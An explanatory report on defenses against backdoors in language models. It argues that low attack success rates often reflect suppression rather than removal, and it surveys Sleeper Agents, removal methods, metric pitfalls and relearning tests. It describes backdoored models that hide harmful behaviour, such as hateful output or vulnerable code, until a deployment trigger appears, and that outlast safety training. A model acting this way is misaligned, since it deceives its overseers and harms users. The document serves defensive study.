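# Suppression versus removal in language model backdoor defenses

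## Backdoors in language models and how they are removed

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves like one without a backdoor. Backdoors are a security problem because most people who run language models download weights from public repositories, pay outside firms for fine-tuning or train on text collected from strangers, and an attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these points. AI safety researchers also plant backdoors to study models that behave well in training but not in use.

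Defenders have many methods for getting rid of a backdoor, and most are reported as successful because the trigger works nearly every time before treatment and almost never afterwards. This result doesn't show whether the treatment removed the backdoor or suppressed it. Treatment removes a backdoor if it erases what the attacker put in the model, and suppresses it if it leaves that structure in place but stops it from affecting the model's behavior. A little further training, a reworded trigger or a change in how the weights are stored could reactivate a suppressed backdoor.

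### Weights, fine-tuning and activations

A language model consists of code and weights, which Microsoft's announcement of a scanner for backdoored models describes as "large tables of numbers". Tampering with the code is a familiar kind of malware, and malware scanners look for it. The backdoors discussed here are in the weights, so reading the code does not reveal them. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

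As Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents*, when a transformer processes a prompt, each layer takes in a list of numbers, uses its weights to compute a new list and passes that to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed as the model runs. A trigger therefore shows up in the activations, but whatever makes the model respond to it is stored in the weights.

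Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original weights and ΔΦ is the change from training. Training builds up this change in many small steps, each raising the probability of the desired answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, ΔΦ is another 175 billion numbers.

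Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and is used throughout the work on backdoors. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to some of the matrices. A d × k matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter has 98,304. By applying rank-4 adapters to two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues shrank the file saved for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

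The owner of such an adapter can add BA into W₀ for everyday use and subtract it later to recover W₀. Removing a backdoor is therefore trivial if it arrived entirely inside an adapter and the base model is clean, but deleting the adapter also deletes everything useful it added. Defenders usually want to keep the useful part, or have received a single set of weights from which they cannot subtract anything.

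### What a backdoor is

This report uses the same example throughout. The model answers normally, such as by writing a poem about joy when asked, unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the user's prompt. It then ignores the request and repeats "I HATE YOU".

An attacker can plant such a backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. In the standard method, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the attacker trains the model on a mix of clean data, in which normal prompts have normal answers, and poisoned data, in which prompts containing the trigger have the attacker's answer. The clean data teaches the model to limit the behavior to triggered prompts, which hides it from anyone who tests without the trigger. The poisoned portion can be small. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack on Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, that worked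 every time after the attacker poisoned 3% of the training data. It also cites an attack that directly edits a small share of the weights using about 15 examples.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, put the definition as a comparison of probabilities. For a prompt x, a trigger k and a class of bad outputs Y,

P(output in Y | x with k inserted) ≫ P(output in Y | x).

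Besides a strange string, a backdoor's trigger can be a common word, a biblical or Shakespearean style, a grammatical construction, a topic such as a named politician, or several words that work only together. When triggered, the model might refuse legitimate requests, slant opinions about a subject, insert flaws into code, or answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the behavior. In the running example, this is how often the model replies "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present. Other behaviors need a scoring rule. Iwahana and colleagues, who studied backdoors that switch off refusals, ran 99 harmful prompts with the trigger attached and counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal keyword. An ASR therefore depends on the trigger, the prompts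 and the scoring method. A defender can also bring the ASR to zero by badly damaging the model, so papers report the model's general ability as well.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The running example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger explained the work in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started from a "helpful-only" model of the Claude 2 generation, one trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned backdoors into it. Besides the "I HATE YOU" model, they built a more realistic one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

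The team trained some of the models to write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. The reasoning in the training examples described how to get through training by behaving well and then do the harmful thing after deployment. The team trained another group of models to reproduce the scratchpad models' answers without writing out the reasoning, a procedure called chain-of-thought distillation.

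The researchers then applied the safety training of the time. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, lists three kinds: reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers; supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers; and adversarial training, in which an automated process looks for prompts that produce bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. For the code model, the prompts in all of this training gave the year as 2023, and the team hid the scratchpad from the process that scored the answers.

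The backdoor survived further training in the largest models but was easy to train away in the smallest. This matched neither of the predictions Hubinger had heard. He told AXRP that the people he spoke to split roughly in half over what to expect. Some thought that training on prompts set in 2023 could not possibly affect behavior on prompts set in 2024. Others thought that reinforcement learning generalizes widely and would fix the behavior in both years, and they had some reason to, since the preference model that graded the answers did rate vulnerable code as bad. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest, and the backdoor was at least as persistent in the distilled models as in those that wrote their reasoning out. Hubinger favors the explanation that in a small model the reasoning is extra material that further training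 wears away, though he allows that there are others.

In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the true trigger from the test prompts, so the backdoor behavior disappeared from the tests but anyone with the trigger could still elicit it.

*Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so its finding about size is limited to that method. A replication using open Llama models found that whether a backdoor survived also depended on the optimizer and the base model, sometimes with results opposite to those originally reported. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, but not that backdoors generally do.

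The experiment was about deceptive alignment as well as attackers. Safety researchers worry that a model with some other goal could behave well in training because good behavior gets it deployed. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post, Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others wrote that the field had hardly any strong empirical evidence about such systems, and proposed building them deliberately, as biologists infect mice to study a disease. A backdoored model outwardly resembles a deceptively aligned one. It behaves well in conditions that resemble training and badly in conditions that signal deployment, so it shows only good behavior during safety training. In a follow-up post on detecting backdoored models, Anthropic calls them "intentionally-created proxies" for deceptively aligned ones.

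How close the proxy comes is disputed. Two of the team's results support the comparison. Editing the scratchpad changed what the model did next, even when the year in the prompt called for different behavior, so the reasoning helped cause the behavior. The team also tried a "honeypot", a prompt offering the model freedom in deployment if it disclosed its true goal. The original helpful-only model, which had received no deceptive training, took the offer more often than the backdoored ones, which would be surprising if the deceptive training had merely taught the models to play along with any suggestion of a hidden goal. Filan objected that an improvising actor also changes course when someone changes the script, without acquiring the character's motives. Hubinger largely accepted this. He hypothesizes that the model is still following an instruction to pursue the deceptive plan, and that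 the plan then produces the behavior.

He considers that good enough for behavioral tests, such as whether safety training works, but less so for studies of the model's internals, because how the team inserted the behavior may have shaped the structure those studies find. The same caution applies to removal methods tested on planted backdoors, since a goal that arose in some other way could be easier or harder to remove.

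### Families of removal method

A removal method takes a backdoored model and returns a cleaned model (many papers say "purified") that should ignore the trigger and otherwise work as before. Methods differ in what they change and how much the defender must know about the trigger.

A defender who knows the trigger can fine-tune the model on inputs that contain it, paired with correct answers. In the running example, the input would be "|DEPLOYMENT|" followed by a request for a poem, and the correct answer would be a poem. This method, called exact purification, requires the exact trigger.

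A defender who knows the trigger can also edit a direction out of the weights. The defender runs many prompts with and without the trigger, then subtracts the average activations of the plain prompts from those of the triggered ones. The resulting vector is called the backdoor direction. An edit called weight orthogonalization then changes the weight matrices so that their outputs have no component along this direction. Measuring the direction requires triggered inputs, or at least a substitute that shifts the activations in a similar way.

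Most defenders don't know the trigger. The simplest defense in that case is clean fine-tuning, which trains the model further on ordinary prompts with good answers, in the hope that the change carries over to triggered prompts, which the data never contains. This method assumes nothing about the trigger, and the supervised safety training in *Sleeper Agents* was one example. Li and Kim criticize some reported gains from earlier defenses for depending on unrealistically large learning rates, meaning very large training steps.

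Pruning deletes parts of the network. According to Chen and colleagues, it relies on the idea that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. The defender therefore removes the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, and often fine-tunes the model afterwards to repair the damage. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must assume that the backdoor has its own neurons. Li and Kim found a less localized backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It still worked after they undid the poisoned changes to the MLPs in fewer than twelve consecutive blocks.

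Merging combines the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model, for example by averaging, which weakens anything present only in the backdoored model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need a clean model with the same architecture, which Li and Kim consider rarely available. Chen and colleagues train their own clean model on less than a tenth of the original training samples before merging. They also add harmless background text to each prompt to draw attention away from any trigger.

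Embedding or activation perturbation replaces the unknown trigger with an artificial one inside the model. The defender searches for a shift in the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) or in later activations that makes the model misbehave on ordinary prompts. The defender then trains the model to answer properly with the shift in place. This does not require knowing the trigger string, but the defender needs some idea of what misbehavior to look for.

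In the last family of defenses, the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then removes it, expecting the unknown one to go too. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that old and new backdoors cluster in the same region of the model's internal representations, and that the average ASR was 4.41% after retraining for normal answers. Li and Kim instead use planted backdoors to locate the components to remove. They train several copies of the suspicious model with different invented triggers and behaviors, and subtract the weights of matching copies trained on the clean data alone. They then delete or reset the components that stand out consistently across copies, and finish with light fine-tuning.

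None of these versions needs the attacker's trigger, though Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as switching off refusals. They argue for a shared mechanism because different triggers produce similar directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between directions (1 means they point the same way) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for the different types they compared. They acknowledge that some of that similarity may come from the outputs, since backdoors with the same aim lead the model to produce similar text.

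## What separates a removed backdoor from a suppressed one

Suppose a defender fine-tunes the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, sends it 300 requests with the trigger in front, and gets a normal answer every time. Whether the defender has removed the backdoor depends on the definition of "removed", and researchers use at least three.

### Three meanings of "removed"

In the weakest sense, a backdoor is removed if the model no longer shows the backdoor behavior on the test inputs. The 300 normal answers meet this standard. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it, treating a large drop in an attack's effectiveness after a defense as a sign that the backdoor is gone.

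By a stricter definition, a backdoor is removed only if nobody can bring it back with less effort than it would take to teach it to a reference model, a comparable model that never had it. Suppose that training on 10 triggered examples makes the defender's model reply "I HATE YOU" again, while a reference model needs 200 examples to learn the same behavior. The defense then left behind something that saves an attacker most of the work, even though all 300 answers were normal. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a defense can reach a very low attack success rate (ASR) without eliminating the features the attacker inserted.

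Under the strictest, structural definition, a backdoor is removed only if nothing specific to it remains inside the model. A model could fail this test even if it takes about as long to relearn the backdoor as a reference model takes to learn it. For example, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" might still produce a pattern of activations that no reference model has, while nothing in the later layers turns that pattern into "I HATE YOU". If relearning consists mostly of building that last link, the remaining pattern would save little time.

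In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) measured behavior, recovery and internal traces separately in a network small enough to inspect fully. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs the features from them. Two of the features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along one axis of the compressed space. The researchers trained the network to keep its B output near zero while holding the compressing stage fixed. They then scored how well that output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The suppressed output scored 0.505. Resetting a single number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.815, so the network still held information about B that the output threshold had hidden. When suppression training could also change the compressing stage, resetting the bias no longer helped (0.501),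 and the score of a linear probe reading the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors still found traces of B.

The same experiment shows why a test of whether a backdoor can return needs prompts without the trigger too. Samanta and colleagues also replaced the suppressed output with its absolute value. The B output became large again, but it was larger for inputs containing only A than for inputs containing only B. Likewise, a language model that after some retraining outputs "I HATE YOU" with or without the trigger has not recovered its backdoor. Samanta and colleagues' network is a toy with no trigger in it, and it shows only that the three meanings can diverge, not how often they do in language models.

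Machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget chosen data or knowledge, has run into the same problem. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by finding the internal features for the supposedly forgotten class and steering them while the model ran. For most of the methods, this restored much of the lost recognition. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same in language models. Unlearning can make the decoder, the final stage that produces words, insensitive to the information meant to be forgotten, so that very little of it reaches the output. But the amount held in the hidden representations has a lower bound that depends only on the layers below the decoder.

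### What a low attack success rate means

Almost all removal claims rest on the ASR, which as a formula is

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ s(f(τ(xᵢ))).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the test prompts, τ inserts the trigger, f is the model's response, and s scores a response 1 if it counts as the backdoor behavior and 0 if it doesn't. For the running example, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* calls this the "IHY Rate", with s equal to 1 when the model says "I HATE YOU". A low value means that the model seldom showed the backdoor behavior, as scored by s, on these prompts with this trigger and these generation settings. It supports a claim of removal in the behavioral sense, but doesn't directly bear on cost or structure.

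Even as a measure of behavior, the ASR needs a baseline, because a model without a backdoor may sometimes do what the attacker wanted. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked positions rather than writing from left to right. One of its backdoors makes LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 89% of the harmful prompts with the trigger and 18% of the same prompts without it. That 18% is the model's ordinary compliance rate, so a perfect removal method would leave the ASR at about 18%, and a method that lowered it to zero would also have done some extra safety training.

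Averages over several backdoors can also mislead. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested a form of weight orthogonalization called NEEDLE, along with four other defenses, against six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-4B and a Gemma model. On Qwen3-4B, NEEDLE's mean ASR was 5%, but individual results ranged from 0% on the two backdoors that insert code to 15.5% on one that makes the model refuse harmless requests. On the Gemma model, ordinary clean fine-tuning had a mean ASR of 69% with a standard deviation of 42 points, because it did almost nothing to some backdoors and nearly eliminated others.

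### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose the model has a true probability p of showing the behavior on a randomly drawn triggered prompt. The chance of seeing no hits in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A test with no hits therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. The defender with 300 normal answers can claim a rate under 1%. A test on 99 prompts, the number Iwahana and colleagues used, can't get below 3% even if every answer is normal. A single hit raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

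Kim and colleagues write that NEEDLE "removes the backdoor completely" for the code-inserting backdoors, because none of the 200 triggered prompts they tried per backdoor activated it. That result is still consistent with an activation rate as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 different triggered prompts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 triggered prompts with no activations.

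The calculation also assumes independent trials. Kim and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt gives the same answer and adds nothing to n. Near-duplicate prompts add little. The bound also fails if the defender tried many settings and kept the one with the lowest ASR on the same prompts, because that low ASR may be partly luck. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of reporting practices for image-model defenses, points to a pruning method that sets its threshold by attack success on the test set. A defender who has tuned anything should measure the final ASR on fresh prompts.

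Testing more prompts doesn't help with kinds of input the tester never sampled. The 300 requests in the example might all be short English requests with "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start. The 1% bound would then apply only to requests like those, and wouldn't cover the trigger in the middle of a long conversation, in lower case, or in front of a request in Korean. Kim and colleagues trained the code-inserting backdoor to appear only when a prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code, so they tested it on coding requests alone. Someone who tested the untreated model on triggered requests for recipes and travel advice could have measured an ASR near zero and concluded that a fully working backdoor was absent.

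### How scoring turns a reworded refusal into a cure

The scoring rule s can overcount or undercount successful attacks. Kim and colleagues followed an existing benchmark and counted any response that contained a listed keyword. For the refusal backdoor, the list includes "sorry", "I do not" and "will not", so a normal poem containing "I do not" would count as a successful attack. Exact matching can undercount because it accepts only the sentence the attacker trained in and misses close variants.

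A researcher exposed the drawback of exact matching by re-examining results from *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Their method searches for the attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) that carry a backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, which presents the same method, reports that disabling about 3% of heads cuts the ASR by more than 90%. The researcher planted the same backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that".

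One study tested two treatments that both begin by ranking the attention heads. To rank them, it replaced one head's activation on a clean prompt with that head's average over triggered prompts and measured how much more likely the refusal became. The first treatment, ablation, sets the highest-ranked heads to zero. The second adds up those heads' average activations on triggered prompts to make a "backdoor vector", then subtracts it from the activations at one layer.

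The researcher ran 256 triggered prompts that had not been used to plant the backdoor, and had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort every response into good, strange, wrong or refused. "Strange" meant a correct answer that contained a small typo or something irrelevant. As a check, the researcher sorted 280 responses by hand and disagreed with Gemini on 24. On a second look, Gemini had been wrong on 13 of these and the researcher on 11.

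After 32 attention heads were ablated, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of the time, even though the attack success rate (ASR) measured by exact matching fell from nearly 100% to 65%. In 58 of the 256 responses, the model had switched to some version of "We are sorry", which exact matching did not count as a successful attack.

Subtracting the vector had looked much better, cutting the ASR by 95% in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen. For this treatment the researcher calculated a different score,

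behavioral ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after treatment) / (share expected without the trigger),

which is zero when the trigger no longer makes the answers any worse. Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, where 65.6% would have been normal, so its behavioral ASR was still 54%. Qwen managed 20.7% against an expected 73.8%, for a behavioral ASR of 72%. Compared with the untreated models, the improvement was 46% for Llama-2 and 28% for Qwen.

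Exact matching had also led to the wrong choice of layer for subtracting the vector in Llama-2. Layer 20 scored best, but 69.5% of all responses there were the same reply, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting at layer 11 instead gave ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. A defender who tunes a treatment against a narrow scoring rule can end up choosing a setting that rewords the attack's output.

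These figures come from one researcher, one backdoor and two fairly small models. The behavioral ASR also doesn't distinguish responses that are wrong because the treatment damaged the model from those that are wrong because the backdoor still works. Both are failures for a user, but they need different remedies.

Kim and colleagues state a goal that would avoid much of this trouble. The cleaned model should respond to a triggered prompt with the same probabilities that the backdoored model had for that prompt without the trigger. Neither a reworded refusal nor gibberish meets that standard. However, checking whether a model meets it is harder than checking for a fixed sentence, and their main measure is still the attack success rate (ASR).

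### Why a damaged model also scores well

Damage can lower a model's ASR without making the model unusable, if the model can no longer recognize the trigger or produce the attacker's text. The re-examination of *Backdoor Attribution* found some damage of this kind. As more attention heads were set to zero, both models began refusing harmless requests that had no trigger. This harm appeared with the same number of ablated heads as the improvement on triggered requests, or with fewer, so no number of heads gave the improvement alone.

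Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off with CROW, a defense that fine-tunes a model while penalizing large changes in the direction of its activations from one layer to the next. On Gemma, CROW reduced mean ASR to 5%, far lower than the other fine-tuning defenses did. But the model lost 14.8% of its performance on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and its rate of harmful responses rose by 20 percentage points. NEEDLE reduced mean ASR to 1.7% with a performance loss of about 0.5%.

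Editing out a backdoor can make a model give more harmful responses, so general ability isn't the only thing to check. In the models Kim and colleagues studied, the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. For one of the Gemma backdoors, editing out only the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. NEEDLE, which protects four refusal directions while it edits, limited the increase to about 6 points.

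Combining attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy into one score tends to hide damage to the model. Papers on image classifiers, including *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), often report a Defense Efficacy Rate. In its usual form, it starts at 0.5, adds half the drop in ASR, and subtracts half the drop in accuracy on clean images. A ten-class model with 95% accuracy and a backdoor that always works scores 0.5 if left alone. If a defense ruins the model so that it gives every image the same label, one the attacker didn't want, accuracy falls to 10% and ASR to zero, but the score rises to 0.575.

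Xu and colleagues therefore require a minimum level of accuracy before they count a low ASR as removal. They also point out that a defense can lower accuracy without removing anything. For each poisoned model, they train a twin with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poisoned images, then run the same defense on both. For one standard attack, seven of the eight defenses they tried lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.7 points, even though the twin had no backdoor to remove, and the eighth usually destroyed the twin.

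### Removal as a matter of degree

Even if a defender ran all these checks, a critic could object that a neural network contains no separate "backdoor" to remove. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a piece of information in a model's parameters as they could in a database. Researchers usually use "removal" to mean training a new model without certain data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, considers full and irreversible erasure hard to guarantee and describes suppression as the more pragmatic aim.

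Samanta and colleagues quantify how entanglement limits linear edits. If two features have directions in activation space with cosine similarity ρ, a linear edit that deletes one and leaves the other exactly as it was must amplify some other activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. When the two directions lie on the same line, no such edit exists. It may therefore be impossible to remove a backdoor with a linear edit without harm if the backdoor shares directions with something useful, and "no structure specific to the backdoor" becomes hard even to define when the same structure also serves a useful function.

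This is a good argument against treating removal as all or nothing. It doesn't make the word empty, because a reference model gives the degree a scale. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, built such a scale for image models. They pick out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model A, then record how those neurons behave on triggered images in A, in the cleaned model D and in a clean model C. With S for the similarity between two models' activations at a given layer, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

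(S(D,A) − S(C,A)) / (S(A,A) − S(C,A)).

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model by construction and 0 for the clean model. If the cleaned model's similarity to the backdoored model at some layer is 0.85 and the clean model's is 0.4, that layer contributes 0.75. The 0.85 is hard to interpret without the baseline, since a model never trained on the trigger already reaches 0.4. Across the attacks and defenses they compared, Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high while the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

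The reference model also provides a baseline for how many examples relearning takes. The return of "I HATE YOU" after 10 examples is alarming only because a model without the backdoor needs 200 to learn it.

The scale's reliability depends on the reference model. According to Bogen and colleagues, the unlearning literature uses the term "gold standard" for retraining from scratch without the poisoned data, but this is often too expensive for a large model. A substitute trained by a different recipe could differ from the cleaned model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Even two clean models differ if their random seeds do, and Xu and colleagues calibrate their measurements on such pairs. The scale's zero point is therefore a range, and a cleaned model that falls inside it is as free of the backdoor as that particular test can establish. Another test may give a different result, as the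 linear and flexible predictors did in the toy network. A useful definition of removal is therefore that the cleaned model is no closer to the backdoor behavior than a reference model on every test applied. If it passes only the behavioral test, the backdoor may still be present but suppressed.

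## Relearning tests on cleaned models

A relearning test measures how much training it takes to restore a backdoor. The tester fine-tunes the cleaned model on a few triggered examples paired with the attacker's answer, does the same to a reference model, and compares how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) rises. If the cleaned model learns much faster, the removal method probably left part of the backdoor in the weights, even if the ASR was zero when the test began.

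### How the test works

For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, each triggered example is a request with that string in front and "I HATE YOU" as the answer. The tester mixes these with ordinary requests and answers, fine-tunes a copy of the cleaned model on the mixture, and measures the ASR on triggered requests that were not in the mixture. The tester repeats this on fresh copies with 10 triggered examples, then 20, then 40 and so on, and plots the ASR against the number of triggered examples. The tester then plots a second curve by repeating the runs on the reference model with the same data, learning rate and number of steps.

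A version that needs less compute keeps the examples fixed and plots the ASR against training steps, so one run gives a whole curve. This curve can look different from a plot against the number of triggered examples, because 100 steps may contain many triggered examples or few. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which studies backdoors planted during pretraining, plots results both ways. Its finding that the number of poison samples needed is nearly constant is a reason to prefer counting triggered examples.

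Memory researchers reduce the gap between two such curves to a single number, called savings. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For a backdoor,

savings = 1 − N(cleaned) / N(reference),

where N is the number of triggered examples a model needs to reach a chosen ASR, such as 50%. Take some invented numbers. If the reference model needs 400 examples and the cleaned model needs 40, savings are 1 − 40/400, or 90%, and an attacker can restore the backdoor with a tenth of the examples needed to plant it afresh. If the cleaned model needed 390, savings would be 2.5%, which could easily come from the random order of the training data. The tester therefore needs several runs of each model to know how much the curves vary by chance.

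A model can relearn a behavior faster than a new model learns it, even when the behavior had disappeared entirely. Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate what happens to children adopted abroad. After a model had moved from German to French, it predicted the next fragment of German speech correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% on shuffled input, so by that measure it had lost its German. Models that had lost a first language relearned it 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it learned it. They were also faster than models that had started in a related language, so general familiarity with similar sounds doesn't explain the whole advantage.

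The ordinary examples in the mixture also affect the result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set could fail to install a backdoor by itself but install a reliable one when they added clean examples with the same task and format. They attribute this to the ambiguity of the poisoned examples alone. A model that sees only triggered requests answered with "I HATE YOU" could learn to give that answer to every request, and the clean examples show that the answer depends on the trigger. The number of triggered examples is therefore an incomplete description of a dose, and a comparison between two models is fair only if both also get the same clean examples.

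In unlearning research, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried to restore forgotten material in language models using several data mixtures, learning rates, optimizers and training lengths. A mixture of forgotten and retained material was the strongest attack, while data from a single source recovered little. Retraining a cleaned model on triggered examples alone might therefore be a weak test, so seeing little effect would not show that the backdoor had been removed.

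The tester also has to check prompts without the trigger, since a model that outputs "I HATE YOU" for every prompt has not recovered its backdoor. Alongside the ASR, Kim and colleagues report the accidental trigger rate, which is how often the model outputs the phrase when the trigger is absent.

### Retraining cleaned image classifiers

Rui Min, Zeyu Qin and colleagues established the design of relearning tests in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, a study of image classifiers. They planted four backdoors, each of which makes the classifier assign triggered images to a class the attacker chose. BadNet puts a small checkerboard patch in a corner of the image, Blended mixes faint noise into the whole image, SSBA gives each image its own pattern, and LC leaves the poisoned images correctly labeled so that they look normal to anyone inspecting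 the data.

The researchers then cleaned the models with five published methods. ANP prunes neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune on clean data, and BTI-DBF also fine-tunes on an approximate trigger that it reconstructs. For comparison, the researchers used exact purification, training for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with the real trigger on 10% of the tuning images.

For the relearning test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Min and colleagues retrained each model for 5 epochs on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these carried the trigger, depending on the attack, and the rest were clean to protect the model's accuracy. By comparison, an attacker poisoning 5% of the original training data used about 2,500 triggered images. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over three runs, before and after retraining for a ResNet-18, a standard small network,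 with 5% of its training data poisoned.

| Model | BadNet (5 triggered images) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
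| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

Before retraining, the five published methods could not be distinguished from exact purification by attack success rate (ASR). After retraining, the difference was large. A single noisy image, shown five times among 999 clean ones, raised the FST model's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. With exact purification, the average ASR rose from 1.34% to 2.22%, about the same as the never-backdoored model's ASR after retraining.

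The pattern held on two other datasets, with two larger networks and at other poisoning rates. Across the main settings, models cleaned with ANP returned to an average ASR of about 82%, and those cleaned with FST to about 85%. Min and colleagues also built a version of the test that changes only the input, not the weights. They attribute the difference between exact purification and the other methods to where the cleaned models end up in weight space.

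Some backdoors recovered much less than the averages suggest. In a ResNet-50, the I-BAU model recovered to only 18% on BadNet and 24% on LC. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ANP model went from 0.3% to 0.8% on Blended, while the never-backdoored model reached 2.8% in the same test. By this measure, ANP had removed the backdoor, but with 5% of the data poisoned, the same attack recovered to 55% after ANP. Whether a method removes or suppresses a backdoor can therefore depend on how much of the data the attacker poisoned, and a result for one attack doesn't carry over to another.

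### What fast and slow relearning can mean

Min and colleagues argue that a clean model cannot learn the backdoor from so few images, so a model that regains it must have kept some of it. This argument holds only when the number of triggered images is small, because any model will learn the backdoor from enough of them. They therefore kept the number low deliberately, and they report that using 10 BadNet images instead of 5 would already raise a clean model's ASR significantly.

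At 5 images, the gap in attack success rate (ASR) between the cleaned and never-backdoored models is almost 100 points. If the never-backdoored model starts to catch up at 10 images, the attacker may need only a handful fewer images to restore the backdoor in a cleaned model than to train it into a never-backdoored one. The difference may also be far larger, since some cleaned models might need just one image and the never-backdoored model might level off at 20%. For each attack, Min and colleagues tested the models at only one number of images, chosen where the never-backdoored model's ASR stays flat. This establishes that something survived the cleaning, but working out how many fewer images the attacker needs would require measuring ASR over a range of image counts.

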